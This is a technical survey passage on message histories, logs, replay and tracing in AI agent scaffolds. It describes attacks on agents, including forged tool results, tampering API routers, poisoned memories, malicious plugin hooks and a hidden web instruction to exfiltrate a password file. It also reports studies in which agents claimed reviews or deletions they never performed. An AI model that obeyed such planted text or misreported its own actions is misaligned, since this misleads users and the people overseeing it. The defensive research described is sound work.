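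The scaffold should therefore create one key for each intended action and keep it. A key stored only in the message history could also be lost during compaction. Keys work only if the service supports them, though, and the scaffold can't add that support. In LIMBO's default version, which Li modelled on common services, only two of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key accepted one.

Without keys, extra software in front of the tools did little to help the strongest models and sometimes made things worse. One version checked for an earlier effect before any repeat and added a note telling the model so. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicates on slow requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect a pending request either.

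### Logs written before the action

A crash leaves the same uncertainty as a timeout. Databases handle crashes by recording each intended change in a write-ahead log before making it. When the software restarts, an intention logged with a result means the action finished, while one without a result means it may or may not have happened. An agent that logs only completed actions would have no sign that an action needed checking.

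*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to agents at Meta. A database can undo or redo an interrupted change automatically because changes have a fixed form, but an agent's action can be any program the model writes. After a crash, LogAct has a model read the log, inspect the environment and work out how far the action got. In a test that involved processing many files, the agent resumed without repeating finished work. The researchers acknowledge that a model's inspection can't guarantee a clean recovery.

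No log can keep the history completely in step with executed actions. *L3M* (2026), which describes another log-based agent, notes that performing an action and recording its result are two separate operations, so a crash can happen between them. The service being called then has to support an idempotency key or a status check.

Durable execution services such as Temporal and Restate go further than a simple log. They save the result of each step and, after a crash, rerun the program using the saved results instead of repeating the finished steps. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, these services need a developer to define in advance the steps and how to undo them, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes.

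*AgentRewind* (2026) takes an agent back to an earlier point by restoring the conversation and the files and reusing the recorded results of earlier tool calls. Because those tools don't run again, a refund made before that point won't happen twice.

A refund issued after that point is more troublesome. Rewinding removes it from the conversation, but the money has still left the shop's account, so the model may issue the refund again. L3M's log keeps entries that a rewind has hidden from the model. A scaffold could use these entries to tell the model which effects outside the conversation have not been undone.

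### Transactional tools

Another approach is to delay effects until the agent has finished a group of related actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether software can reverse them or hold them back. For a holiday booking, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email until all the reservations have succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the hotel and car and discards the email.

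The researchers tested Atomix on 30 simulated customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault in each call. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with 0% to 7% for six of the alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying saved results did about as well, at 53%. Atomix stood out more in a separate email test, where it held back all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. Real systems should have far fewer faults, so the gains in ordinary use would be smaller.

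Delaying an effect creates another difference between what the model receives and what has happened. When the model calls the tool to send the email, Atomix returns an acknowledgement that the email is queued. If the model then tells the customer that the email has been sent, that is false at the time and stays false if the booking fails. The scaffold has to give the model the final outcome as well as the acknowledgement.

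Once an effect has left the system, a transaction can't erase it. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes a similar design, promises rollback only for local data. For outside effects, it can only keep an audit record or compensate with a further action, such as charging the customer $80 to reverse an extra refund. The history should then contain both the refund and the reversal, because both happened. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against relying on a model to find the right compensating action, since the model may hallucinate one.

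Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### How often agents report actions that did not happen

An agent can make a false report because its history is false or incomplete, or because the model misreports a correct history. Li's experiment includes many cases of the first kind. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to suspect a problem.

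Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied reports that contradicted the agent's own history. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and counted a file as seen if even one distinctive line from it had reached the context. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap.

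The models misled users in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time and otherwise admitted that it had skipped some. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim only 10% of the time, but in 66% of cases it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. These rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work, because newer models may behave better and reviewing many files invites shortcuts.

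The best evidence for ordinary coding comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. For example, an agent reported that it had fixed a database, but its new code discarded every command meant to create the tables. The agent had edited the code, so the 37% figure covers much more than invented actions.

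Agents also report actions they never took. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures reported by users and found that 10.3% were false accounts of what the agent had done. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that returned what looked like web search results without running its search tool.

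Software can catch many of these reports by comparing them with the history. Yang and colleagues built a detector of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for false claims. Such a detector would flag a reported refund that had no matching tool call. But it would miss the false claim that $400 is on its way to the customer with the cracked phone case, because the history contains a $400 refund and a confirmation. To find that error, the software would have to query the payment system.

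## Forged histories and untrusted intermediaries

False histories can be deliberate as well as accidental. Suppose a customer could add two messages to the shop's message history: a call to `look_up_order` and a result listing a broken $80 headset that the customer never bought. The chat template gives the forged result the same header as a genuine one, so the model has good reason to issue a refund. The middleware allows the refund because $80 is under the $100 limit.

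A model cannot detect a forged message from its format, because software assigns the role marker no matter who wrote the message. The model also has no memory of its earlier calls to check the history against. At best, it can notice that the forged message contradicts something else in the context.

Structural checks miss deliberate forgeries just as they miss accidental mismatches. *When History Lies* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, adds misleading messages to existing conversations. It keeps a test case only if every message has an allowed role, every tool call and result has the required fields, and all the original messages remain in order. A scaffold that ran the same checks would accept all of these histories.

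### Histories from a client or from storage

Forging a history is easiest when the user's own device holds it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins that they found on more than 10,000 websites. With eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, the visitor's browser sends some or all of the earlier conversation with each new message, and nothing checks whether the visitor has changed it. All eight accepted forged chatbot messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages, the highest-ranking kind.

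In the researchers' experiments, forged histories made unintended behaviour, such as writing computer code for a visitor, three to eight times as likely. Strict system prompts could block unrelated tasks like this but gave limited protection against misuse of the chatbot's tools. None of the eight plugins' dashboards showed the forged messages, so a site owner who read the log would have seen an ordinary conversation. The developer of the most popular plugin fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The experiments used older models, so the figures may be different now, but a better model cannot perform the missing check.

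A history loaded from storage carries the same risk if outsiders can write to the storage. *Trusted Message History*, a documentation page for the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, warns that a forged tool result can misrepresent what a tool returned and steer the model's next step. In the toolkit's Python version, a forged message can also run a tool directly, because the agent executes a tool call in the last message of the history without first calling the model. Whoever wrote the message therefore chooses the tool and its arguments. In the refund example, a forged call to `issue_refund` would go straight to the middleware, and the model would have no chance to refuse.

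For developers who have to accept such histories, Strands Agents provides a function that removes tool calls from the end until the last message has none. It may need several passes because deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end. This stops the agent from running a forged call directly, but forged results elsewhere in the history still reach the model.

### Why encryption ends at the router

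A history can also change on its way to the model. Scaffolds normally connect to other services through TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS stops anyone between the two ends of a connection from reading or altering the messages. But when a developer sends requests through a router, the router is one of the ends, so it can read and alter them.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The router decrypts the request, chooses one of its accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credentials and sends the request on through a second encrypted connection. The response comes back the same way. Although both connections are encrypted, the router can read the full text of every request and response, and can change either before forwarding it.

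If a router changes a request, the model works from a context that the scaffold did not build. If the router changes a response, the scaffold may run a tool call that the model did not generate. The scaffold then appends the altered call to the history as an assistant message, so the model's next response continues from that call.

People use routers to save money, to reach models unavailable in their region, or to switch between providers without changing their software. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular agents and chat programs for which a custom connection made sense and found that 23 allowed one.

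### How many routers interfere

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into responses. To avoid detection, two routers interfered only under certain conditions. Seventeen accessed cloud credentials the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key had passed through it.

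The researchers also showed how an honest router can become dangerous. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly secured decoy services, and other people's traffic soon began passing through the decoys. These handled two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking the user.

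A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found less interference. It tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, screened 3,332 responses to harmless requests about code and software installation, and confirmed no cases of injected content.

The two results are compatible. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu's team also excluded services that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface, so their sample probably came from a more respectable part of the market. They sent isolated requests and ran no tools, so they could have missed a router that interferes only during longer sessions. Neither sample was random, so nobody has a good estimate of how common malicious routers are.

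Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so in repeat tests 11 to 18 days later. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The researchers could not tell whether these routers had added hidden text to the context or just counted tokens differently. Answers to factual questions differed noticeably from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap routers and two of the ten others, but this difference between price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

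### What agents do with an altered response

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured what happens after a router alters a response. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into recorded runs of three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. They tested four levels of intervention, from crudely replacing the whole response to generating a new one that reads naturally throughout.

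Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level. That is unsurprising for the main test, in which the agents ran in modes that approve every action automatically. More worryingly, stricter modes didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so it doesn't affect calls the model didn't generate. Some agents have a built-in review step, but the review requests went through the same router.

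The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. One was an allowlist of web domains and software packages. The other was a review of each tool call by a separate model, reached through a direct connection to its provider. The table gives the share of malicious calls blocked, with the range across four reviewing models:

| What the router did | Allowlist | Model review |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the whole response | 35% | 50% to 64% |
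| Added a tool call to the response | 44% | 40% to 51% |
| Inserted a call and reworded the explanation to match | 31% | 42% to 52% |
| Regenerated the response around the call | 31% | 39% to 51% |

Harmless calls made up 30% to 44% of the calls the allowlist blocked and 9% to 53% of those the reviewing models blocked. Part of the weakness is in the review process itself, because edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, never triggered a review. Better reviewing models might catch more of the rest. The exact rates are specific to three tasks and a handwritten set of attacks, with each combination run once.

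Developers might not notice anything wrong from the results. Fu and colleagues found that the agent's success rate was only about 1 to 7 percentage points lower in altered runs than in normal ones, depending on the model. In Luo and colleagues' programming exercises, 62% of solutions passed the public tests with a tampering router, compared with 65% without one. Of the solutions that passed despite the tampering, 99.7% contained the weakness the router had planted.

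### Other ways for outsiders to write into the context

Tool descriptions, stored memories and extensions can also carry text from outsiders. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and identifies 284 distinct attacks on agents, the largest group of which involves tools and tool servers. It points out that an attacker may insert text long before it takes effect. A poisoned tool description can affect the model as soon as the scaffold loads it, but a false memory does nothing until an agent retrieves it, perhaps in an unrelated session weeks later. By then, the conversation that produced the memory may be hard to find.

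*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment in which attackers who could only send ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. Attackers can also use website content. Kaya's team found that 15 of the 17 chatbot plugins could copy text from the site's pages, including customer reviews, into the chatbot's context. Seven of them inserted it as a system message, so a stranger's review could have the same authority as the shop's own rules.

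Extensions can act without involving the model. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied plugins that start out harmless and later receive an update with new hooks. The scaffold runs the hook scripts itself, so the model cannot refuse. In 1,000 runs on seven scaffolds, 77% produced the intended harmful effect. Three scanning tools together missed 47.5% of the malicious files. The 77% figure assumes that the user has installed the plugin and received the update, so it does not measure a typical user's risk of attack.

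Attacks that start in different places often end in the same kind of tool call, which middleware can block. Chu's argument that a defence at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another is therefore too pessimistic as a general rule. It does hold for hooks, because a filter on the model's input never receives the hook's command.

### Which defences protect integrity

A defence protects integrity if it stops software from accepting forged or altered messages. Other defences only help detect such messages or limit the damage they do.

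| Defence | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Server-held history | Protects integrity against clients | Routers, and false data from tools |
| Signed responses | Protect integrity against routers | Needs the provider's cooperation |
| Attested router | Protects integrity against the router's operator | Needs the operator's cooperation |
| Tracking of data origin | Helps detect untrusted data before an action | Labels can get lost or be wrong |
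| Screening by a model | Helps detect suspicious calls | Plausible forgeries |
| Logs | Help detect tampering afterwards | The action has already happened |
| Checks at the point of execution | Block some harmful actions, whatever caused them | Harmful actions that satisfy the rules |

The evidence for these defences is patchy. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a defence to a particular attack, but only 278 in which anyone had tested the defence against that attack.

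Keeping the history on the server is the simplest measure. The browser sends only the new message, and the shop's software adds it to a history that the customer can't edit. Nine of the chatbot plugins already did this or something similar. Strands Agents recommends building the history only from the application's own records, or from storage that only the application can write to. Keeping the history on the server protects the shop from a customer who invents a purchase in a forged tool result, but the customer can still lie in an ordinary message. It also doesn't protect against a router, which receives the history after it leaves the server.

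### Signed responses

A provider can protect its responses from routers by signing them. It creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed content hasn't changed. In a scheme called sign-c, developed by Luo and colleagues, the signature for a response covers

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s is the session, t is the turn, q is the request and c is the part of the response that the scaffold acts on. H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint. The function κ puts messages into a standard form, which for a response contains the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.

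The standard form is necessary because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would invalidate a signature on the exact bytes even though the meaning was the same. Including the session and turn prevents a router from reusing an old response. If it took a signed call to refund $80 and replayed it on a later turn, the turn number would no longer match.

A small program next to the agent recomputes b and rejects the response if the result doesn't match. This program must be configured beforehand to expect signed responses from the provider and to use the provider's key. Otherwise the router could remove the signature, and the response would look as if it came from a provider that doesn't sign. The program can get the key directly from the provider's website or have it built in.

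In tests on a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%. Defences that examine content did much worse. CaMeL, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, reduced the success rate of tampering from 75% to 50%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 87% to 38%. CaMeL treats the model's response as trusted, but a router can alter that response.

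The basic signature doesn't cover the text of the reply, so a router could change "Your refund is on its way" to "Your refund was refused" and the signature check would still pass. An optional encryption layer prevents this by hiding the message body from the router.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that covers the whole response. This is harder when the provider sends a response in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain:

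chain_i = SHA-256(chain_{i−1} ∥ h_i),

where h_i is the hash of piece i together with its position, ∥ joins two values, and the starting value comes from the request. If anyone adds, removes, alters or reorders a piece, the final value changes. A trusted intermediary can make a deliberate change, such as deleting a card number, and sign a receipt for it. So far, Guan has tested only a prototype in simulated conditions.

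As Guan acknowledges, a signature shows that a particular party vouched for a response. It doesn't show that the response is true, that no hidden prompt was in the context or that a particular model produced it. Most developers also can't use signatures yet. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) reports that the April router study found no major provider that signed its tool calls, and that none of the four agent frameworks it tested checked the integrity of responses.

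### Attested routers

Xie and colleagues change the router so that the provider's help isn't needed. Their system, AEGIS, handles the messages inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it, a process called attestation. The user first inspects the program's published source code, builds it and notes the fingerprint. At the start of each session, a small program on the user's computer compares this fingerprint with the one from the enclave and sends nothing if they differ.

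The part of AEGIS that handles messages has only 851 lines of code and forwards each message unchanged. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave, where the operator can manage them without access to the messages. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack from the April study, including credential theft. A signature alone doesn't prevent that theft, because the router can still read what it forwards.

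For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 came from relaying the message and would occur even without the enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for 4 MB, roughly the size of a million tokens of English text. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Model calls in the tests took about a second, so the added delay shouldn't deter anyone from using AEGIS.

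Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is trustworthy. Claude Code found all ten faults that researchers planted in a small test version, and Codex found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which earlier research has used to reconstruct some of the text. AEGIS also can't convert between providers' formats, one of the conveniences that attract people to routers. A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, so it will help only if customers refuse to use routers without attestation.

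### Tracking where data came from

Signatures and attestation protect a message in transit, but a genuine tool result can still contain a stranger's text. Software can label each piece of data with its origin and use the labels when the agent proposes an action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies this to approvals in a web browser. In one test, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends $5,000 to a thief. An ordinary approval message repeats the button's label, so the user approves. With the card, the user sees the real action, recipient and amount, all marked as coming from the page, and denies the request.

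Role labels must remain accurate through every change the scaffold makes to the history. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines a scaffold that converts the history to plain text before summarising it, with roles written as ordinary labels such as "[Assistant thinking]:". Text from outside can contain the same labels, so the summariser may attribute it to the user or the agent and include that false attribution in the summary.

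Other evidence in the history sometimes exposed these forgeries. When the agent had already inspected a suspicious script, even an elaborate forgery with a fake tool result succeeded only once in 50 attempts, compared with about half the time without that inspection. Software can check claims about the agent's actions and tool results against the stored transcript. A forged user approval is harder to disprove because the user may approve something at any time, which is another reason to collect approvals through a separate button.

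### Checks at the point of execution

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that developers can install without help from a provider or router: a gate that blocks any action its policy doesn't allow, screening for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can edit afterwards. According to Xie and colleagues, malicious routers could evade all three. The log helps investigators, but it contains the response the router delivered, which may differ from the one the model produced.

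A gate is still worth having because it applies the same checks whether a call came from the model, a router or a forged history. How much it stops depends on what it checks. The shop's $100 limit would block a large fraudulent refund but allow an $80 refund for a headset that nobody bought. If the tool server also compared each refund with the shop's order records, it would reject the $80 refund too, because the forged purchase exists only in the message history.

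## Tracing what the model saw

When the customer with the cracked phone case complains that only $40 of the promised $400 refund arrived, a developer may start with the chat transcript, which shows only a $400 refund and a confirmation. To explain the missing $360, the developer needs a trace, which is a structured, time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls and the changes made between them.

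### What a trace has to contain

A trace of the refund might look like this, with invented identifiers:

| Event | Caused by | What the trace stores | In the transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 30 | The context: assembly rule version 14, applied to events 1 to 30, fingerprint `7c1e` | Only some of the messages |
| 32 | 31 | The model requested, the model that responded, temperature and reasoning effort | No |
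| 33 | 32 | The raw output, including control tokens | No |
| 34 | 33 | The parsed call: `issue_refund`, $400 | Yes |
| 35 | 34 | The supervisor's approval of $400 | No |
| 36 | 35 | The middleware's change from $400 to $40, with the rule that caused it | No |
| 37 | 36 | The executed call: `issue_refund`, $40 | No |
| 38 | 37 | The result: "Refund issued" | Yes |

Events 36 to 38 explain the complaint, and event 31 gives the developer the context in which the model asked for $400.

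The scaffold can save the whole context, or save only the inputs used to build it and the version of the assembly rule. The developer needs that version to rebuild the context, because a later one might produce a context that the model never received. A fingerprint of the original context lets the developer check that the rebuilt one is identical.

The raw output matters because a parser can discard a valid tool call, as vLLM's did with Kimi K2. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the settings the developer requested and the settings the software sent to the provider. The links between events matter most when several tools or agents run at once. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so a developer has to join the logs to follow one request. Passing a shared identifier from agent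 to agent would make this easier.

### Message histories derived from event logs

Some scaffolds keep an append-only event log and compute the message history from it before each model call, much as Google's Agent Development Kit builds each context from its session.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, works this way. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of events. Messages, tool calls, results and summaries can go to the model, while pauses, state changes and compaction requests are only for the software. When OpenHands compacts a conversation, it adds an event with the summary and a list of the events it replaces. Before the next model call, it leaves out the listed events and inserts the summary. The original events stay in the log, so a developer can still compare the summary with them.

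Saving events adds little delay and takes little storage. In a test with 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations, saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds and rebuilding a conversation's full state took 4.1 milliseconds. Model calls typically take between 1 and 30 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay. The median conversation took up 380 KB.

*L3M* describes a similar design that also logs budget changes and hook decisions. The design computes the history as a pure function of the log, so the same log always gives the same history. It then converts the history into each provider's format, so a developer who wants the exact request also needs the version of the conversion code that was used.

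A reader can also use an event log to find where a particular statement came from. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a log in which each event can point to the event that caused it. Its example is an agent that researches companies for investors. The demonstration run has 671 events, including 103 model calls, and a reader can trace a claim about a company's revenue back to the model call that produced it.

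Such tracing works only if nothing rewrites the log. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) examines a system whose log is supposed to be append-only. If some events lack certain fields, a repair routine rewrites the entire file without keeping a backup and fills in the *current* workspace. An old event could then appear to come from the wrong workspace.

### How replay works

To reproduce a failure, replay uses the recorded outputs instead of calling the model and tools again. Running the agent again is unreliable because a model can give different outputs for the same context, even at temperature zero, and the order data may have changed since the failure.

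Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, computes a fingerprint of each model request from the messages, the model's name, the tool descriptions and the required output format. During replay, it returns the recorded response if the fingerprint matches. Editing a prompt changes the fingerprint, so the default mode makes a new model call. A strict mode instead stops at the first event that differs from the log, which helps find code that depends on something unrecorded, such as the current time. The developer can also branch off partway through a run, so changing a setting at step 150 of 200 requires new model calls only from that step onwards.

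*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses replay to test fixes. Developers mark the points at which the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next, and Chronicle saves the input and output at each one. In a "cut-point" replay, some of these points return their recorded outputs while others run with new code.

One of Chronicle's six test incidents involves a shop's refund tool that took the refund amount from the order's identifier, so order 4417 could receive a refund of $4,417. To test a new limit on refunds, Chronicle replays the model's recorded tool call and runs the corrected tool on it. The test passes if the tool blocks the refund. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded output, it would be useless, because it would return the excessive refund whether or not the code had a limit.

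In all six incidents, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and harmless edits. The tests also detected 51 of 192 small changes made to the corrected tools, such as reversing a comparison. None of the 141 undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, and 110 of them were impossible to detect from a single recorded incident. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per marked point.

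These results show that the mechanism works, but the incidents have only three steps each and use simulated models. Replay can also fail in several ways:

- **Hidden inputs.** A tool that reads a clock or a database may depend on information missing from its recorded input.
- **Unmarked calls.** If the developer forgets to mark a call, it runs live during the replay.
- **Changes of order.** Chronicle notices if a marked point runs more or fewer times than before, but not if the same calls happen in a different order.
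- **Streaming and parallel calls.** Chronicle saves a streamed response only in its finished form and doesn't capture tool calls that run at the same time.
- **New requests.** After a fix, the agent may ask for an order that it never looked up in the original run, so there is no recorded answer.

*Replayable Financial Agents* recommends deciding in advance how to handle unmatched requests and resetting any simulated environment between attempts. A live refund tool also needs a test version of the payment system, or each replay could send the customer more money.

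### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Developers often want to use one monitoring tool with several agent frameworks, which requires common names for the recorded fields. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, represents a run as nested spans, each a timed step. It already had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent (Greptime, 2026). Its conventions for generative AI add one, along with spans for calling a model and running a tool.

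OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sorts the fields by how strongly it recommends recording them:

| Level | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Kind of operation, provider | Kind of operation |
| Required in some cases | Requested model, conversation identifier, type of error | Type of error |
| Recommended | Responding model, temperature, reason for stopping, token counts | Tool's name and description, call identifier |
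| Only if the developer opts in | System instructions, input and output messages, tool descriptions | Arguments, result |

By default, a trace of the phone case refund would show that `issue_refund` ran without an error, but not the $400 or the $40. With the opt-in fields, it would also show the $400 in the model's output. It would show the $40 in the tool's arguments if the software recorded them after the middleware changed them. The conventions have no field for the change itself, so the shop would have to add one.

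The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. In late August, they were still marked "in development" and the repository had no official release. Existing tools still use an older version of the conventions by default, so two tools that follow them may use different fields.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether traces like these are good enough to find the source of a failure. It used 312 runs of a simulated agent system, 216 of them with a fault. In each faulty run, one component selected the wrong record early on, and a later step updated that record without any error. Five language models read the traces and tried to identify the step where the fault began.

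With the full trace, the models found the right step between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. With only the fields that fitted the OpenTelemetry conventions, they could almost always tell that a run had failed but found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. Without the text of each component's decision, no model found it.

The gap is so large partly because of how Zhu and Pu designed the test. They built pairs of runs that differed only in where the fault began, so the decision text was the only useful clue. They also used a conservative selection of OpenTelemetry fields, and the opt-in messages could restore some of the missing text. Real failures will often leave other clues, but some won't. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-date memory that enters at step 3 and causes a failure at step 18. OpenTelemetry's spans don't record how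 old a memory is.

Incomplete traces can also lead models to give confident wrong answers. When Zhu and Pu gave the five models traces that fitted two different causes equally well, two of the models named a single cause every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient.

### Monitoring from outside the agent

A scaffold's trace covers only what passes through the scaffold. If a model runs a script, the trace contains the command but not the files the script deletes. A monitor running in the operating system can record those effects.

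*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to load a monitor into the Linux kernel. The monitor copies messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make. It then matches these actions to the model's responses by checking whether the agent started the program, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and whether the same file name or address appears in both.

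In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction that made a coding agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the sequence from opening the page to sending the file, and a second model identified it as an attack. The recording doesn't require the agent's cooperation, so it could also be used to check an agent's claim to have run tests by showing whether the test program started.

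AgentSight's matching fails when an action's effect comes much later. For example, an agent might schedule a script to run in an hour, and the operating system would then start it without the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to everything the agent touches, identifying the exchange with the model that led to the action. If the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens or runs it.

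In the researchers' test, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled attack back to the model's earlier output. It also traced a harmful command in one session to an instruction that an agent had saved in `AGENTS.md` during another session. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they did not test this.

Both teams measured how much longer Claude Code took to finish three tasks with a monitor running:

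| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Each figure comes from only three or five runs, so differences of a few points may be noise. The overhead seems acceptable for most uses, but the accuracy is less certain because both papers rely on a few case studies. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe labels unrelated actions or misses related ones.

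These monitors also record activity on only one computer. On the shop's machine, they could record the refund request sent to the tool server, but not whether the payment went through. If the shop uses a router, they capture the request the scaffold sent to the router, which may differ from the one the model server received.

### A notation for describing contexts

A trace shows the contexts of one run. To understand why they look as they do, a developer also needs to know the assembly rule, which is often scattered across the scaffold's code. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* proposes a notation for writing the rule down, called ACDL. The refund agent's rule might look like this:

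```
RefundAgent[@T]: {
  S: SHOP_RULES
  U: env.customer_message[@1]
  ForEach(t: range(1, @T - 1)) {
    A: resp.tool_call[@t]
    T: sys.tool_result[@t]
  }
}
```

`@T` is the number of the current model call. `S`, `U`, `A` and `T` are the system, user, assistant and tool roles. Names in capitals are fixed text. The prefixes show where the other text comes from: `env` for the outside world, `sys` for the scaffold's own stored state and `resp` for the model's earlier responses. On the third call, the loop adds the first two tool calls and their results. If the scaffold replaced old results with placeholders, a condition inside the loop would show when it did so.

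The paper works out OpenClaw's and OpenCode's rules from code and recorded requests, then uses ACDL to compare them. After compaction, both put a summary near the start of the context, but under different roles, a difference that would be easy to miss in the code. OpenClaw introduces the summary in a user message, while OpenCode adds a user message that asks what has happened so far and presents the summary as the assistant's answer.

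Small differences like this can affect results, at least with older models. When the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the same history arranged in seven different ways, its success rate ranged from 72.8% to 77.5% on reasoning tasks and from 48.5% to 54.4% on programming tasks. The best arrangement for reasoning wasn't the best for programming. They report that these changes made little difference to stronger models on the same short tasks.

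ACDL leaves out the exact wording, so nobody can rebuild a context from it alone. It also doesn't cover tool descriptions sent in a separate field, because the provider decides where to put those. It works best in design documents and papers, as a readable companion to the versioned code.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which altered the models or the underlying API:

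| Start | Change | Models affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after a break | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
| 16 April | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

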